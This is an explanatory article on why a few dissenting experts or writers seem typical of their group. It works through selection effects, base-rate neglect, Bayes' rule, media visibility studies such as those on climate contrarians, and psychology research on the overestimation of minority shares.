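# Why one standout in a group of experts or writers draws so much attention, and how to correct for it

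## What the problem is, and the statistics it rests on

In many fields, most specialists hold similar views on a question and a few hold very different ones. Outsiders can often name one of the dissenters, such as the economist who expects a collapse or the scientist who rejects the standard account, but not the colleagues who disagree. They can then easily assume that this person is typical of the group. Psychologists, statisticians and political scientists have each studied parts of this process, more often with faces, names and demographic groups than with experts or writers.

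In an invented example, a hundred commentators write about a country's economy. Ninety-seven expect next year to look much like this one, and three expect a crash. A month later, an outsider who sometimes reads the business pages remembers mainly one commentator, who predicted a crash, and tells a friend that economic commentators are gloomy.

The three who expect a crash are *standouts*, members of a group whose views or results lie far from those of the rest. The other ninety-seven are the *orthodox majority*, whose views lie close together. Calling them orthodox does not imply that they are right, and there may well be a crash.

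The outsider could have ended up with that one memory in several ways. Perhaps editors ran the dissenter's columns more often than anyone else's. That is a *selection effect*, a difference between what an observer sees and what exists, caused by the process that picked the cases. The probability that a member with a given trait reaches the observer is that trait's *visibility rate*, written p(x), and a view with a high rate will look more common than it is. The column also differed from its neighbours in a way that drew the eye, which psychologists call *salience*. Later the outsider judged how common gloom was by how easily a gloomy commentator came to mind, a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*.

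The outsider made two errors. The first was not asking what fraction of all commentators expect a crash. That fraction, 3%, is the *base rate*, which is how common a trait is in the whole group. Giving it too little weight is *base-rate neglect*. The second was treating the remembered columns as a random sample, which Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, call *selection neglect*. The two errors can occur separately. A reader may know that newspapers prefer alarming columns and still not know how many commentators there are.

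### Why a large group almost always has a standout

A group doesn't have to be unusual for this to happen. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of holding an extreme view, independently of the others. The chance that none of n members is extreme is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is extreme is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten members, just over 50% for 69, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. At the 3% rate of the invented commentators, a new group of 100 from the same source would include at least one dissenter 95% of the time.

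The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller put the general point in its best-known form in 1989. According to MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, they held that even the most outlandish event becomes probable given enough chances to occur. Counting an event as surprising if its odds are one in a million, they expected close to 100,000 surprising events a year in the United States. Giving each of 250 million people one chance a day produces about that number.

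The 63% figure assumes that commentators form their views independently, which they plainly do not, because they read each other. If they drift towards a common view, a group of 100 will contain a standout less than 63% of the time. If editors reward writers for differing, each writer's chance of taking an extreme view rises above 1%. Outsiders also do not fix the topic in advance, which can only make a standout more likely. If the same hundred people write on ten unrelated topics, with a 1% chance of an extreme view on each, there are a thousand chances for somebody to stand out, and the probability that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000.

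The formula counts members beyond a fixed line, but we can also estimate how far out the furthest member will be. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest of ten draws is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table. For larger groups, we can use the expected range, which is the average gap between the highest and lowest draws. The bell curve is symmetric, so the highest draw is expected to be half that range above the mean. Rick Wicklin, in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, lists expected ranges of 5.0151 standard deviations for 100 draws and 6.4829 for 1,000, so the highest draw is expected to be 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, respectively.

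To turn these into something a reader might meet in a newspaper, suppose the commentators each forecast next year's unemployment rate, and that their forecasts average 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Multiply the expected highest draw by 0.5 and add 5:

| Size of group | Chance of at least one member with a 1-in-100 view | Expected highest draw, in standard deviations | Highest unemployment forecast |
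|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.54 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 6.6% |

The average forecast is 5% in every row, and the gloomiest forecast rises only because there are more forecasters. Comparing two professions by their most extreme members therefore tends to make the larger one look more extreme, even when views are distributed the same way in both.

The growth slows as the group gets larger. Going from 10 members to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) plots the expected range for groups of up to 1,000, and it rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. A common shortcut for the expected maximum, the square root of 2 ln n, is an upper bound. For 100 draws it gives 3.03, while the true figure is 2.51, and Wicklin advises against approximations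 of this kind even for fairly large samples. These results assume a bell curve. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few members account for a large share of the total, the furthest member lies much further out.

### Three questions that get run together

The outsider's memory of one gloomy commentator can serve as an answer to three different questions.

1. What is the group like?
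2. Is the standout right?
3. Whom is it worth reading?

You can find out what the group is like by counting. In the invented group, the counts are 97 and 3, and they would be the same if the crash came tomorrow. Whether the standout is right depends on the economy, and counting commentators can't settle that by itself. Whom to read depends on what the reader already knows and how much time they have.

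Attention to a member is *disproportionate* when that member's share of the attention is larger than their share of the group. One commentator in a hundred is 1% of the group, so if half of what the outsider remembers about economic commentary comes from that one person, the attention is fifty times the proportionate amount. An outsider who uses those memories to judge what the group is like will conclude that about half of all commentators expect a crash, when 3% do.

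Giving the three dissenting columns more attention than their share of the hundred may be quite sensible. The other ninety-seven say much the same thing, and a reader has most of it by the sixth column. Someone who read the hundred in random order would get through 24 orthodox columns on average before reaching the first dissenter. A reader who wants the best case for expecting a crash does better to go straight to the three dissenters.

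The most extreme member of a group is seldom also the most accurate or the most informative, so the standout is not necessarily the best person to read. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates groups whose members are each scored on two related traits, and finds how closely the traits must correlate for the same member to have an even chance of coming top on both. The correlation must be about 0.78 in a group of ten and 0.91 in a group of a hundred. For comparison, the same page treats 0.95 as typical of the correlation between a person's scores when they take the SAT, the American college entrance test, twice. Having unusual opinions is too loosely tied to accuracy for the two to correlate nearly this strongly.

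The page also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that two traits are unrelated because different members lead on each. In a group of twenty, with a correlation of only 0.25, the same member leads on both traits 11% of the time, compared with 5% if the traits were unrelated. If boldness and insight are even weakly positively correlated, the boldest commentator is likely to be more insightful than one picked at random, but still very unlikely to be the most insightful of the hundred. The correlation might also be zero or negative.

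### Bayes' rule in odds form

Whether the standout is right is a question about evidence, and the standard tool for it is Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so, to borrow an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12 of winning. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

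odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the outsider finds an unsigned column by one of the hundred commentators under an alarming headline. Before the outsider reads the headline, the odds that a dissenter wrote the column are 3 to 97. Suppose also that 95% of the dissenters' columns carry alarming headlines, and that 10% of the orthodox ones do too, because headline writers like alarm. The likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, so the new odds are 28.5 to 97, a probability of 22.7%. The headline is strong evidence, since it makes a dissenting author more than seven times as probable. But the author is still probably orthodox, because there are so many more orthodox commentators.

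The numbers come from a drug-testing example by the philosopher James Joyce in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*. Joyce distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how far an observation moves a probability, from total evidence, which is where the probability ends up. He says people commit the base-rate fallacy when they confuse the two. The gap between them can be much wider than in the headline example. Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue, affects about 1 person in 15,000, and a certain set of eye problems is ten times as common among those who have it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) calculates that a person with the eye problems still has only about 1 chance in 1,500 of having the disease.

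The likelihood ratio of a second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again only if the two pieces are independent given whether the claim is true. So the odds should not be multiplied once for each of three dissenters who rely on the same newsletter, or for each of ninety-seven orthodox commentators who rely on the same government forecast. This is one reason the odds that the dissenters are right are not 3 to 97. That ratio is the odds that a commentator picked at random is a dissenter, and how much a headcount bears on the truth depends on how the commentators reached their views.

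The rule also implies that the mere existence of a standout proves little. Suppose each commentator has a 3% chance of predicting a crash if one is coming and a 1% chance if none is. In a group of 100, at least one member will predict a crash 95% of the time in the first case and 63% of the time in the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would move even odds to 3 to 2. The evidence is weaker in a larger group. With 300 members, the two chances are almost 100% and 95%, and the ratio falls to 1.05.

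A full count of the dissenters is more informative. On the same assumptions, and with members who judge independently, exactly three dissenters in a hundred are 3.7 times as probable if the crash is coming as if it is not. An outsider who remembers one gloomy commentator, but doesn't know how many others dissented, has only the ratio of 1.5.

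## How the unusual member comes to be shown more often

The outsider could not count the dissenters because most of the hundred columns never reached them. Editors promoted some columns, friends forwarded a few, and the rest went unread. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of filtering with one formula. Let f(x) be the true distribution of a trait x, such as how gloomy a commentator is, and let p(x) be the visibility rate. Then:

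observed share of x ∝ f(x) × p(x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the actual shares. If p(x) is the same for every x, it cancels out, and the observer has a fair sample, though perhaps a small one. The sample is biased only when visibility varies with the trait.

Suppose that in a month the outsider comes across each of the 97 orthodox commentators with probability 0.02 and each of the three dissenters with probability 0.4. On average, the outsider sees 97 × 0.02 = 1.94 orthodox commentators and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 dissenters. So the dissenters make up 3% of the group but 1.2/3.14, or 38%, of the commentators the outsider sees.

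The same calculation is quicker with odds. The true odds of a dissenter are 3 to 97, and a dissenter is 20 times as visible as an orthodox commentator, so the observed odds are 60 to 97, which is a 38% share. This is Bayes' rule again, with "this person reached me" as the evidence. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so the share would still be 38% if the outsider saw each orthodox commentator with probability 0.002 and each dissenter with probability 0.04. Dissenters would make up 6% of what the outsider sees if the ratio were 2, 13% if it were 5, and half if it were about 32.

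The 38% is an average over many months or many readers, and the mix an individual reader sees can be much more skewed. If each column reaches the outsider independently of the others, the outsider has a 14% chance of seeing no orthodox columns in a month, and a 44% chance of seeing at least one dissenting column and at least as many dissenting columns as orthodox ones.

### Three patterns of visibility

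Brundage and colleagues distinguish three patterns that p(x) can follow. We can compare them using the unemployment forecasts from the previous section, which average 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

The first is *homophily*. People tend to live near, work with and read others who resemble them, so p(x) is highest for views close to the observer's own. If the true distribution is a bell curve and visibility falls off smoothly with distance from the observer's view, the average the observer sees lies between the true average and their own view, and the spread looks narrower than it is. Homophily therefore hides dissenters from readers with ordinary opinions.

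In the *squeaky wheel* pattern, p(x) rises in the same direction for every observer. Politicians, for instance, hear most from constituents who write letters and come to meetings, and those people are richer and older than the rest. If gloomy forecasters try harder to get on television than cheerful ones, every viewer will overestimate how gloomy forecasters are on average.

In the *man bites dog* pattern, named after a journalists' saying about what counts as news, the probability p(x) of being shown rises with distance from the usual view in either direction, so both the very gloomy and the very cheerful get extra exposure.

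To put numbers on these, suppose that one percentage point makes a threefold difference in each case. Under homophily, a forecaster one point away from the reader's own expectation is a third as visible as one who shares it. Under the squeaky wheel, each extra point of forecast unemployment triples visibility. Under man bites dog, a forecast one point from the average is three times as visible as an average one. (In the homophily and man bites dog rows, the logarithm of p(x) changes with the square of the distance, which is the form Brundage and colleagues use for homophily.)

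| Pattern of visibility | Average forecast seen | Standard deviation seen | Share above 6% | Share below 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone (the truth) | 5.0% | 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Homophily, reader expects 5% | 5.0% | 0.40 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Homophily, reader expects 6% | 5.4% | 0.40 | 5.4% | under 0.1% |
| Squeaky wheel | 5.3% | 0.50 | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Man bites dog | 5.0% | 0.74 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

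Man bites dog is the only pattern here that overrepresents both extremes. Forecasts more than a point from the average make up under 5% of all forecasts but 18% of those shown, while the average stays accurate. A reader who checked the average against a survey of forecasters would find nothing wrong, yet still believe the profession is far more divided than it is.

A high visibility rate also inflates a rare view's share of appearances proportionally more than a common view's. A ratio of 20 raises a view held by 3% of the group to 38% of appearances, nearly thirteen times its true share, but raises a view held by half the group to 95%, less than double its true share.

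Brundage and colleagues mention a second version of man bites dog, in which people report something because it is rare, so p(x) falls as f(x) rises. In the limiting case, p(x) is inversely proportional to f(x), the two cancel, and every view appears equally often. The 97 and the 3 would then each fill half the page. An editor who wants one voice from each side of every question produces this result. Critics of journalism call it *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as equal when the experts are divided very unequally. If two of the three dissenters changed their minds, the last one would appear three times as often, and readers could not tell from the coverage that anything had changed.

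### How large the ratio is in practice

The ratio of 20 in the example is invented, but the sociologist Rachel Wetts measured a real one, for organisations rather than individual experts. Wetts sorted thousands of press releases on climate change from 1985 to 2013 by whether they supported or opposed action, then used plagiarism-detection software to find traces of them in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. According to Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020), the papers covered about 14% of the releases opposing action and about 7% of those supporting it, a ratio of about 2. Opposing releases were 10% of the total but, if the rest all supported action, about 18% of those covered.

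The measured ratio was 2, which nearly doubles the apparent size of the minority but leaves it looking much smaller than half. Some of the advantage may also come from who sent the release rather than what it said. The newspapers covered about 16% of press releases from business coalitions and trade associations, against 9% for other kinds of organisation. They covered only 2.9% of those from bodies that specialise in science and technology.

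Coverage of American politics has a similar tilt. Researchers writing in Nieman Lab (2021) compared the ideology of all members of the House of Representatives with that of the members who spoke on six cable and broadcast networks, using 46,218 transcripts from 2005 to 2013. Ideologically extreme members got to speak more often than moderates, probably because unusual views are more newsworthy. The Journalist's Resource, summarising a 2017 study of newspaper and television coverage between 1993 and 2013, reports that far-right Republicans received more of it than far-left Democrats, perhaps because they made more noise.

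Politicians have an incentive to be extreme on television that scientists may not have, so these results apply only loosely to experts. *When scientific experts come to be media stars* (Neresini, Giardullo and colleagues, 2023) analysed 213,875 articles from eight Italian newspapers during the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, following the 25 most quoted scientists in each of eight periods. Some became highly visible despite a modest academic reputation. Having been in the media before the pandemic and holding an institutional post both helped scientists stay visible.

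The first of those advantages reinforces itself, since editors find it easier to use a commentator they have used before. Neresini and colleagues propose a model in which journalists also favour people who answer messages quickly, can be brief, and are already in their contact book. People can have all these advantages without holding an unusual opinion. During the most critical phases, the Italian papers tried to reassure their readers, and official experts suited that purpose. Visibility can therefore favour orthodox experts, and a model in which p(x) always rises with dissent would have been wrong about Italy in 2020.

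### Climate contrarians and climate scientists

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) gives the most detailed comparison of dissenting and orthodox voices. It covers 386 prominent climate contrarians and 386 climate scientists. The contrarians came from three merged lists: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think-tank that disputes mainstream climate science; lead authors on a 2015 report produced with Heartland; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate disinformation. They included politicians and business people as well as academics. The scientists were the 386 most cited authors in a collection of about 200,000 research papers on climate change.

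Petersen and colleagues then searched about 100,000 media articles on climate change for the names on both lists. Nearly all the articles were in English, and they dated from January 2000 to October 2016. The researchers repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets, including the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, Reuters and Fox News. In a further count, they compared the 224 contrarians who had at least one paper in the research database with the 224 most cited scientists.

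| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 and 386 | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
| 386 and 386 | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 0.77% |
| 224 and 224, all with papers | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
| 224 and 224, all with papers | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

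(Petersen and colleagues give the 5% gap as 1%, but their own article counts make it nearly 5%.)

The 49% lead depends heavily on who is on the list, because most of it comes from politicians, business people and others who had not published on the subject. Contrarians with no paper in the database appeared in 9,402 articles that featured none of the 224 contrarians who had one. The equivalent figure for the less cited scientists was 1,634, and the difference accounts for about nine-tenths of the contrarians' overall lead. The lead also comes from outside the mainstream, since the 30 selected outlets carried only 11% of the articles.

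When the comparison was limited to published academics in mainstream outlets, the orthodox scientists were ahead by 38%. Petersen and colleagues argue that this lead is still small compared with the difference in the two groups' research. The 224 scientists had written 12,665 papers to the contrarians' 3,367 and had 7.6 times as many citations. Contrarians averaged 15.4 media articles per published paper, and scientists averaged 1.04. The 162 less cited scientists left out of this comparison averaged 1.66, so choosing the most eminent scientists does not fully explain the gap.

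The contrarians' 49% lead is over a sample of climate scientists, not the whole field. Petersen and colleagues note that they took equal numbers from populations of very unequal size. They believe their list of contrarians is fairly comprehensive, but they counted about 50,000 other researchers in the field besides the 386 scientists in their sample. Articles that quoted only those other researchers are missing from the scientists' total, so climate science as a whole may well have had more coverage than the contrarians.

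For individuals the bias probably runs the other way. Even among the 386 most cited scientists, the median was 5 articles, compared with 22.5 for the contrarians. Less cited scientists presumably appeared even less often, so a contrarian was probably many times as visible as an ordinary climate scientist, though these data can't show how many.

The counts also don't distinguish articles that relied on a contrarian as an expert from those that dismissed them as a crank. Petersen and colleagues partly checked this by reading 2,256 articles from six American and British news organisations. Journalists mostly only mentioned contrarians or quoted them on something other than science, and were more likely to quote scientists on the science or publish articles by scientists. The exceptions were Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, which treated the two groups more equally.

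Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) disclosed in a clarification, *Addendum*, that eight people had qualified for both lists. Several had qualified only because they shared a surname with a prolific climate scientist, but a few were highly cited researchers who had associated with contrarian views. Petersen and colleagues had kept all eight among the contrarians, and said that moving them would not change the main findings. They named the contrarian group's mixed professional backgrounds as the study's most significant limitation.

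The addendum also concedes that it would be circular to use these groups to show that contrarians are more visible than scientists. Some of the contrarians were on the lists because the media had relied on them to represent that view. The comparison of visibility with research output is less exposed to this selection effect, though not immune.

### Posting online

Visibility also varies with the trait on social media, even though no editor chooses the hundred commentators, and the effects of each stage multiply. Brundage and colleagues give an example in which half of a population believes A and half believes B, but two-thirds of a platform's users believe A. If two-thirds of the A believers on the platform post their views and only one-third of the B believers do, four-fifths of the posts support A. Joining doubles the odds of A and posting doubles them again, so even odds become 4 to 1.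 Sharing adds another stage, since users are more likely to share emotional political posts.

Some people post far more than others. Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, reported a Pew Research Center analysis of public tweets by American adults over the year to June 2019. About 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics, roughly 42 times as many per person as everyone else. The median user never mentioned national politics. Among the prolific group, 55% called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of those who did not tweet about politics. Someone reading political tweets at random was therefore mostly reading this 6%, and saw strong partisans more often than if they had picked users at random.

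Reddit, a site of discussion forums, has a similar imbalance. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) covers accounts that posted at least one "toxic" comment, meaning one that software predicted nine in ten readers would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. These accounts were 3.1% of those that commented but wrote 33.3% of all comments. They wrote nearly 16 times as many comments per account as the others, not far below the invented ratio of 20. Under 3% of their comments were toxic, but more than half of all accounts took part in a thread where a toxic comment appeared.

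Attention, like posting, can be concentrated in a few accounts. In *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026), a study of tweets by 8,148 accounts during one week of March 2026, 81 accounts drew 61.5% of the engagement. The figure covers only one topic in one week, and it doesn't measure whether those 81 accounts held unusual views. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* discusses how the structure of a network can also bias what people infer about their peers. In an invented network of ten commentators, nine follow only the tenth. If the tenth predicts a crash, those nine have a feed in which everyone predicts a crash.

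In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to guess the results of the Reddit study. Across three surveys with a total of 1,090 participants, the average guess was that 41% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, about 13 times the true figure. Participants in the first survey guessed that those accounts wrote 38% of all comments, close to the true figure of 33%. They seem to have had a fair idea of f(x)p(x), the amount of material in circulation, but to have mistaken it for f(x), the number of people who posted it.

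Misunderstanding the word "toxic" does not explain the error. In the second survey, participants were good at picking out the comments that the software had labelled toxic, yet all but 8 of the 185 still guessed too high. The size of the error does depend on the definition. If a comment counts as toxic when only half of readers would object to it, 33% of accounts had posted one, and the average guess was about 8 points too high instead of 38. Participants were guessing about anonymous members of the public, so applying the results to columnists or forecasters is an extrapolation. Readers can usually see a columnist's name, so it should be easier to notice that one person wrote six of the ten gloomy columns. A later section covers whether people make such corrections when they can.

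### One columnist at the *New York Times*

In April 2017 the *New York Times* announced that it had hired Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist who had won a Pulitzer Prize at the *Wall Street Journal*. In his first column, published at the end of the month, he accepted that the planet had warmed and that humans had contributed, but argued that advocates of climate policy claimed too much certainty. CNN (2017) reported that the column angered scores of environmentalists and climate activists, many of whom promised on social media to cancel their subscriptions.

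The protest began before Stephens had written anything for the Times. According to DeSmog's *Climate Scientists Canceling Their New York Times Subscription*, a petition against his appointment gained almost 25,000 signatures in seven days, and readers posted proof under a hashtag that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Times reporters asked readers on Twitter to stay, and the heads of the opinion pages and the newsroom both publicly defended the paper. His opponents and his colleagues both brought him to the attention of people who had not read him, which raised his p(x) in the formula.

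Reported cancellations were much lower than the outcry suggested. A Times spokeswoman told reporters that, of the subscribers who cancelled in the week after the announcement, about 2% gave the hiring as their reason (Bangor Daily News, 2017). The paper had 3 million subscribers in total. After the first column, she said that more people were citing the hiring, but that total cancellations for the week still looked like a low single-digit percentage. The paper would not release exact numbers, and it had an interest in playing the matter down.

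No one counted how much attention the other Times columnists received in those weeks, so there is no visibility ratio for Stephens, only a rough one for his critics. Readers who were content with the appointment, or hadn't noticed it, had nothing to post under the hashtag, so an outsider following it would have seen only subscribers who were leaving. The 25,000 people who signed the petition would have made up 0.8% of subscribers even if all of them had subscribed.

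## How the unusual member catches the eye

Suppose a newspaper prints all hundred unemployment forecasts in one table, so no editor has picked among them. A reader with ten seconds can't study a hundred numbers, but will probably look at a forecast of 9% among rows of 5% and skip most of the others. The formula from the previous section still applies, but p(x) is now the probability that the reader looks at an entry.

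The evidence in this section comes from experiments with word lists, discussion groups and grids of faces. None of them studied experts or writers, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation.

### Isolated items and solo members

The psychologist Hedwig von Restorff published the classic result in 1933. She gave people lists to learn in which one item differed in kind from the others, such as a number among nonsense syllables. They recalled that number better than a number in a list of numbers. Psychologists call this the *isolation effect*. The number was easier to remember only because it differed from the items around it, just as a crash forecast stands out only because the other forecasts are 5%. The effect persisted when von Restorff placed the odd item near the start of the list, before learners could tell that it was odd. So surprise on first seeing the item can't be the whole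 explanation, and some of the effect must arise in memory.

Shelley Taylor, Susan Fiske, Nancy Etcoff and Audrey Ruderman applied the idea to groups of people in 1978. In this line of research, participants heard a recorded discussion while looking at slides of the speakers, and the experimenters varied how many speakers appeared to be Black or female. Participants tended to remember more of what the only Black or only female member said, and to think that this person had talked more and had more influence. Klauer, Wegener and Ehrenberg (2002), in *Perceiving minority members as individuals*, use the term comparative distinctiveness for the explanation that minorities draw attention because they are relatively few.

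Penelope Oakes and John Turner objected in 1986 that novelty does not attract attention automatically. They argued that what stands out also depends on what observers want to find out and whether a category helps them make sense of what people are doing. On this view, a reader who wants to know whether to expect a recession will stop at the 9% forecast, but one who wants to know which forecasters cover the north of the country may skip it.

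### Where people look

Khaw, Kranton and Huettel (2021), in *Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions*, tracked people's eyes while they glanced at groups of faces and estimated the proportion of men and women. Participants overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. They also looked disproportionately often at whichever gender was in the minority, and this oversampling increased with the size of their errors. The same participants behaved in the same way with pictures of natural scenes, so the effect is not specific to faces.

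Where people look creates a selection effect. Their eyes settle on roughly three or four places a second, so a two-second view of a hundred faces allows perhaps eight looks. If one face differs from the rest and the eyes always go to it first, then to seven others at random, that face makes up an eighth of the faces looked at but only a hundredth of those shown. People also pick up something from faces they don't look at directly, so their overall impression should be less lopsided.

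The eye-tracking result alone does not show that the extra looks cause the errors. Khaw and colleagues also linked the visual bias to how hard a proportion is to estimate, and people may look longer at the rare category because they struggle to count it.

### How large the overestimates are

Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues argued in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception* (2022) that people notice members of minority groups more readily and so overestimate how many there are. They ran 12 experiments with 942 participants in the United States and Israel. According to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, 82.6% of participants overestimated the minority's share. In the American experiments, participants saw 20 grids of 100 photographs, each for two seconds, and estimated what percentage of the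 faces were Black or white. Students at the Hebrew University estimated what percentage of students on their campus were Arab.

The last column of the table gives the visibility ratio, as in the previous section, that would produce each estimate if participants interpreted what they saw fairly.

| What participants judged | Who judged | True share | Average estimate | Equivalent visibility ratio |
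|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black faces in grids | All participants | 5% (one college programme) | 14.8% | 3.3 |
| Black faces in grids | White participants | 25% | 43.2% | 2.3 |
| Black faces in grids | Black participants | 25% | 43.4% | 2.3 |
| Black faces in grids | White participants | 45% | 58.9% | 1.7 |
| Black faces in grids | Black participants | 45% | 56.2% | 1.6 |
| Arab students on campus | Jewish Israeli students | 9.3% | 31.6% | 4.5 |
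| Arab students on campus | Palestinian Israeli students | 9.3% | 35.8% | 5.5 |

Members of the minority overestimated about as much as members of the majority, which counts against hostility or unfamiliarity as the cause. Participants overestimated both when they answered after every grid and when they answered only after all 20, so the error doesn't depend on a long delay. The two campus rows are harder to interpret than the grids. No student sees the whole campus at once, so students' answers will also have depended on whom they happened to meet and what they heard about.

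In another experiment, which measured speed rather than percentages, students at the Hebrew University detected pictures of women in Muslim headscarves faster than pictures of women in Jewish ones. Speed is a more direct sign of attention than an estimate, because participants don't have to turn an impression into a number.

### Faces or grey discs

In one experiment, Kardosh and colleagues showed 100 white Americans grids in which 25% of the faces were white. Participants overestimated the share of white faces, but by less than they overestimated the share of Black faces when those made up 25%. Kardosh and colleagues took this as a sign that knowing who is a minority in society adds to the effect of rarity on the screen.

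Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority*, accepted that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, which earlier researchers had shown with coloured marbles, but disputed that social factors were involved. The photographs had appeared on a white background, against which darker faces are easier to pick out. When they repeated the experiment with 199 people on white and on black backgrounds, the difference between Black and white faces depended on the background. They then replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, and 195 people gave the same pattern of answers.

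The disc experiments make it more plausible that the findings about race extend to opinions. If rare discs attract attention, a rare number in a table of forecasts might too. The experiments also suggest that the way the newspaper prints the table matters, because a forecast in bold or at the head of a column would draw attention even if the number were ordinary.

Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) answered in the same journal that month with *Reply to Gayet et al.: Minority salience as a social and cognitive phenomenon*. Kardosh and Sklar later cited a preregistered replication of the disputed experiment, one whose plan the researchers had filed in advance.

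### Hedging towards a typical number

A different objection concerns the percentages. In surveys, Americans greatly overestimate the size of small groups. They guessed, for instance, that 30% of the country lives in New York City, when the true figure is 3%. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this error arises when people who are unsure hedge their answers towards a more typical figure, which they call *uncertainty-based rescaling*.

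Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, explain why hedging is reasonable. Someone who comes across three very tall trees of an unknown species should guess that the species is taller than most, but not as tall as those three, because they may have been unusual specimens. The same reasoning applies to a group that seems extremely small. The model assumes that people think of proportions as odds on a logarithmic scale, and that their answer is a weighted average on that scale of what they perceive and what they expected beforehand, called the *prior*. Written with odds, this becomes:

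odds of the answer = (odds perceived)^γ × (prior odds)^(1−γ)

The weight γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, people report exactly what they perceive, and at 0 they report only their prior. Suppose the outsider knows that 3 commentators in 100 expect a crash, but has a prior of 50% and gives the two equal weight, so γ is 0.5. The perceived odds are 3/97, or 0.031. The prior odds are 1, so the second term drops out and the reported odds are the square root of 0.031, or 0.176, which is a share of 15%. The outsider's answer is five times the true share, although their information was accurate.

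Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, fitted the model to the answers of 400 Americans about 24 groups. Asian Americans were about 5% of the population, but participants put the figure at 15%. The model predicts that people who knew the true figure would have said 17%, so the participants' apparently large overestimate was slightly low by that standard.

Participants overestimated every group that made up less than half the population and underestimated every group that made up more than half. This held even for groups that nobody has reason to fear or to see too often on television. On average, participants estimated that about 90% of Americans are 94 or younger, which implies that one in ten is older. The true share is 99.9%. Participants more likely avoided writing a number as extreme as 99.9% than perceived so many 95-year-olds.

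People with less political knowledge or weaker numerical skills hedged more, giving more weight to the prior. Marghetis and colleagues plot four individuals, whose weights on their own information range from 0.32 to 0.80. If all four knew that 3% of commentators expected a crash and had a prior of 50%, their answers would range from 25% down to 6%.

Larger surveys show the same pattern. Landy and colleagues found it in 95 of 98 estimates from a 14-country poll, and allowing for rescaling cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. Guay and colleagues extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors when people estimated what proportion of Americans own a washing machine or have a valid passport.

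A 2025 experiment by the polling company YouGov also suggests that the answering stage matters. YouGov gave some of its 3,906 American respondents two examples, showing how many people 3% and 20% of adults would be. These respondents gave lower estimates for nearly everything, which made them more accurate about gun owners and transgender people and less accurate about pet owners and car owners. The examples contained no information about any of these groups, but they may well have lowered people's idea of a typical percentage.

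The survey evidence has a weakness, though. Landy, Marghetis and their colleagues assume that people perceive the true proportions, then choose the values of γ and the prior that best fit the answers. If people's perceptions were already distorted in the same direction, as Khaw and colleagues' eye-tracking results suggest, the fitted γ would reflect that distortion too, and the model would fit just as well.

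### The reply, and a way to combine the two

Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, made two main arguments against rescaling as a full explanation. First, participants who saw 45% Black faces gave average estimates well above 50%. Under rescaling, an estimate always lies between the perceived figure and the prior, so someone who perceives 45% and whose prior for a minority is at most 50% can't end up at 59%. Second, white people are the majority in the United States, so if anything the prior for white faces should be higher and should pull the estimate up further. But when white or Black faces made up 25% of those shown, participants gave higher estimates for the Black faces.

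The 25% argument depends on the experiment that Gayet and colleagues had disputed, and the 2026 letter doesn't discuss background colour. The 45% argument is stronger, but it may have a similar problem. Rarity can't explain much at 45%, because the other faces were only slightly more common, so the extra attention must have come from something else, such as knowledge of American society or the contrast between dark faces and a white background. Estimates for white faces at 45% on a dark background would help to separate these two explanations.

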